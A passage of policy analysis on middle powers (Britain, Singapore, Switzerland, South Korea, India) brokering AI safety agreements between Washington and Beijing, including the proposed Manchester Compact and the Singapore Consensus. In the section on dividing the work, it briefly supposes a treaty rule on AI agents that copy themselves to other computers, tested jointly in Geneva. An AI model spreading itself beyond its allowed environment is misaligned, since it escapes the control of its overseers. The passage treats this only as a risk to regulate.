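These contacts show that a government can get a superpower to listen, but they don't show that either superpower would let it mediate. Switzerland's was the only one in which the two rivals talked to each other, and Switzerland mainly provided the house where they met. Access can also disappear quickly. A week after meeting Xi, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan might justify a Japanese military response. China soon advised its citizens not to travel to Japan.

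### Britain's plan for Manchester

Burnham's best opportunity will be the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026), where he wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the Miami summit in December 2026, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

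The United States and China both belong to the G20, which is a good reason to use it. But the group decides by consensus and its declarations have no legal force, so the compact would be quasi-binding at most. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, says that few people know what form Burnham wants the compact to take. It adds that he will probably avoid any major step in Miami and start with private talks.

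Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups wrote principles for each country to apply (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). Middle powers led those groups in pairs: Canada with India, Germany with Mexico, Australia with South Africa, and France with Indonesia. But President George W. Bush had called the first summit, and the crisis was already hurting most of the countries taking part. Trump, by contrast, wants no international guardrails on AI, and AI's worst dangers are still forecasts.

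The British plan also mixes brokering with coalition-building. One person familiar with the discussions told Politico that Britain needed something close to a "coalition of the willing". Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) recommends such coalitions, including during the G20 presidency. But Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

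Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes Britain as "noticeably absent" from the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. That absence may help Burnham, because he can offer Washington and Beijing a text that neither has already declined to sign.

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a *Guardian* writer who compares Burnham's ambition with Harold Macmillan's role between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. In early 1963 Macmillan, the British prime minister, urged Kennedy to try again for a nuclear test ban, and they wrote to Khrushchev together. Britain sent a delegation to the Moscow talks that summer, but the American and Soviet negotiators settled most of the text. If this precedent is a guide, Burnham will have the most influence in Washington, before formal talks begin.

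### Singapore and the researchers from both blocs

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 AI researchers from 11 countries, including staff of leading American developers and scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It divides safety research into measuring a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It also looks for subjects on which rivals would gain by sharing results. One developer's accident, for example, can hurt its competitors if the public turns against the whole industry.

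The document shows that Singapore can get experts from both blocs to write a text together. But the researchers did not speak for their governments, and nobody had to give anything up to agree on a list of research questions. Sweden's seismologists went further, with a group whose members were appointed by governments and which ran trials with real equipment. Singapore could do something similar by asking American and Chinese teams to test the same published model and explain any differences in their results. Its ambassador's success with the UN cyber group suggests that Singapore could also chair the political talks.

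### Can a swing state turn secrecy into influence?

Some scholars think the rivalry between the superpowers gives such countries power. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them "technological swing states", middle powers with technical capacity and enough diplomatic freedom to work with both.

Tran's argument starts from the opacity of AI. A modern model has so many interacting parts that even its developer often cannot explain a particular answer, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to keep its details secret. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and incident reports. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's models or promises, so a trusted outsider with good procedures could certify them or translate between the two countries' rules. Tran describes three ways a swing state can gain influence,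 with an example country for each.

South Korea delays and hedges between the United States and China. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for security and chipmaking technology. After Washington restricted chip equipment exports in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers for the Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China. In Tran's view, the waivers gave the companies time to adjust, and both superpowers had a reason not to push South Korea towards the other.

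This is good evidence of self-protection but weak evidence of brokering, because the waivers changed nothing between Washington and Beijing. They were also fragile, as the United States announced in August 2025 that it would end the standing waivers and then gave the factories permission one year at a time. Tran also counts South Korea's favoured status under an American chip-export framework of January 2025 as protection, but the Trump administration dropped the framework that May, before most of it took effect.

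Singapore cooperates with different partners on different subjects, which Tran calls selective alignment. Its submarine cables and data centres make it important to the region, and its 2019 guidelines on AI governance gave companies procedures they could follow without revealing how their models work. Singapore and the United States later published a guide showing how their frameworks match, which is the kind of translation Tran has in mind. But matching guidelines is much easier than certifying that a Chinese laboratory has stopped a forbidden training run.

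Tran's third example is India, which she says changes how governments define the problem. When India hosted the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion from security towards development and access, and similar language appeared in later talks. She expected the 2026 summit in New Delhi to continue this shift. India won both superpowers' signatures there, but partly by moving attention away from the limits that would be hardest to accept.

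Tran does not offer a complete causal theory, and she notes that her study gives too little weight to the EU and leaves out Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the Emirates. In her cases, middle powers protect their freedom to act and spread their own rules and language, but none gets a superpower to accept a limit it had resisted.

Secrecy creates a demand for trusted inspectors, but it also limits what they can check, because the superpowers decide what inspectors may see. If China will not show its model to the United States, it may not show it to Singapore either, and an audit of paperwork can miss a dangerous capability.

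### Dividing the work

Several states could combine their assets, as happened without an overall plan on the nuclear test ban. The ban relied on Swedish scientists, a Swiss venue, a Dutch chair and Australian diplomats, and Austria now hosts the organisation that runs the monitoring network.

Switzerland could host AI talks, Singapore could chair them, and Britain could supply the tests with help from a country less close to Washington, such as Brazil. If the parties wanted a rule on agents that can copy themselves to other computers, the testers would write the test, American and Chinese engineers would try it on their own models in Geneva, and Singapore would draft a clause based on a result both sides could reproduce. If Washington cut off the British testers, the others could continue, though with less expertise.

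The split presidency at Antalya in 2026 shows the danger of dividing authority. Singapore would need sole power to issue a draft and declare agreement. It would also have to avoid sharing delegations' confidential information with the testers, who have their own ties to governments and companies.

Adding brokers would also make it more likely that a superpower objects to at least one of them. If each of three states had a 70% chance of being acceptable to both sides, and the chances were independent, there would be a 34% chance that all three were acceptable. It would be safer to agree on the chair first and let the two superpowers choose testers from a longer list.

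### The sceptics' case

In March 2026, Chatham House (2026) judged that the political economy of AI makes international coordination close to impossible. The United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, while middle powers struggle with a widening gap in capacity. Chatham House advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might make coordination possible.

Middle powers also want different things from AI. Norway is asking for control of frontier models, India wants wider access to the technology, and the Emirates want to sell computing power. Even the EU's members disagree. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, and governments still compete over where to build Europe's computing centres and whose company should lead, according to Brookings. A team of brokers would at least have to agree on what counts as success.

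Many governments are spending money on "sovereign AI", the ability to develop or use AI on their own terms. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), another Chatham House paper, sets out four approaches: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing capacity with other countries, or using systems from several sources. Aligning with one superpower would make it harder for a country to broker an agreement, while using several sources might preserve its contacts with both.

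Sovereign AI projects rarely make a country independent. Japan's Noetra, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so its computing power will remain subject to American export rules. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* says that Britain and Canada lack scale.

These projects can also give a would-be broker a commercial interest in the rules. In 2023 France, home to the promising AI developer Mistral, joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict obligations for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Britain's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital firm, and Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) notes that the unit has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by Google's parent, Alphabet. Chinese negotiators would probably ask about this investment, though a stake in drug design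 need not bias Britain's tests of Google's models.

Former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) wants middle powers to build up sovereign capacity and, at the same time, reform international institutions and negotiate new agreements. The two aims overlap, since a country that trains its own models will have engineers who know how to test other people's. But those engineers are scarce, and a ministry that needs them for a national model may not lend them to international negotiations.

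The balance could change if more countries catch up. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) identifies trends that could start a shift towards a market with several AI powers. Middle powers would then have more leverage over the United States and China, but an agreement would also have to limit and inspect the middle powers' own developers.
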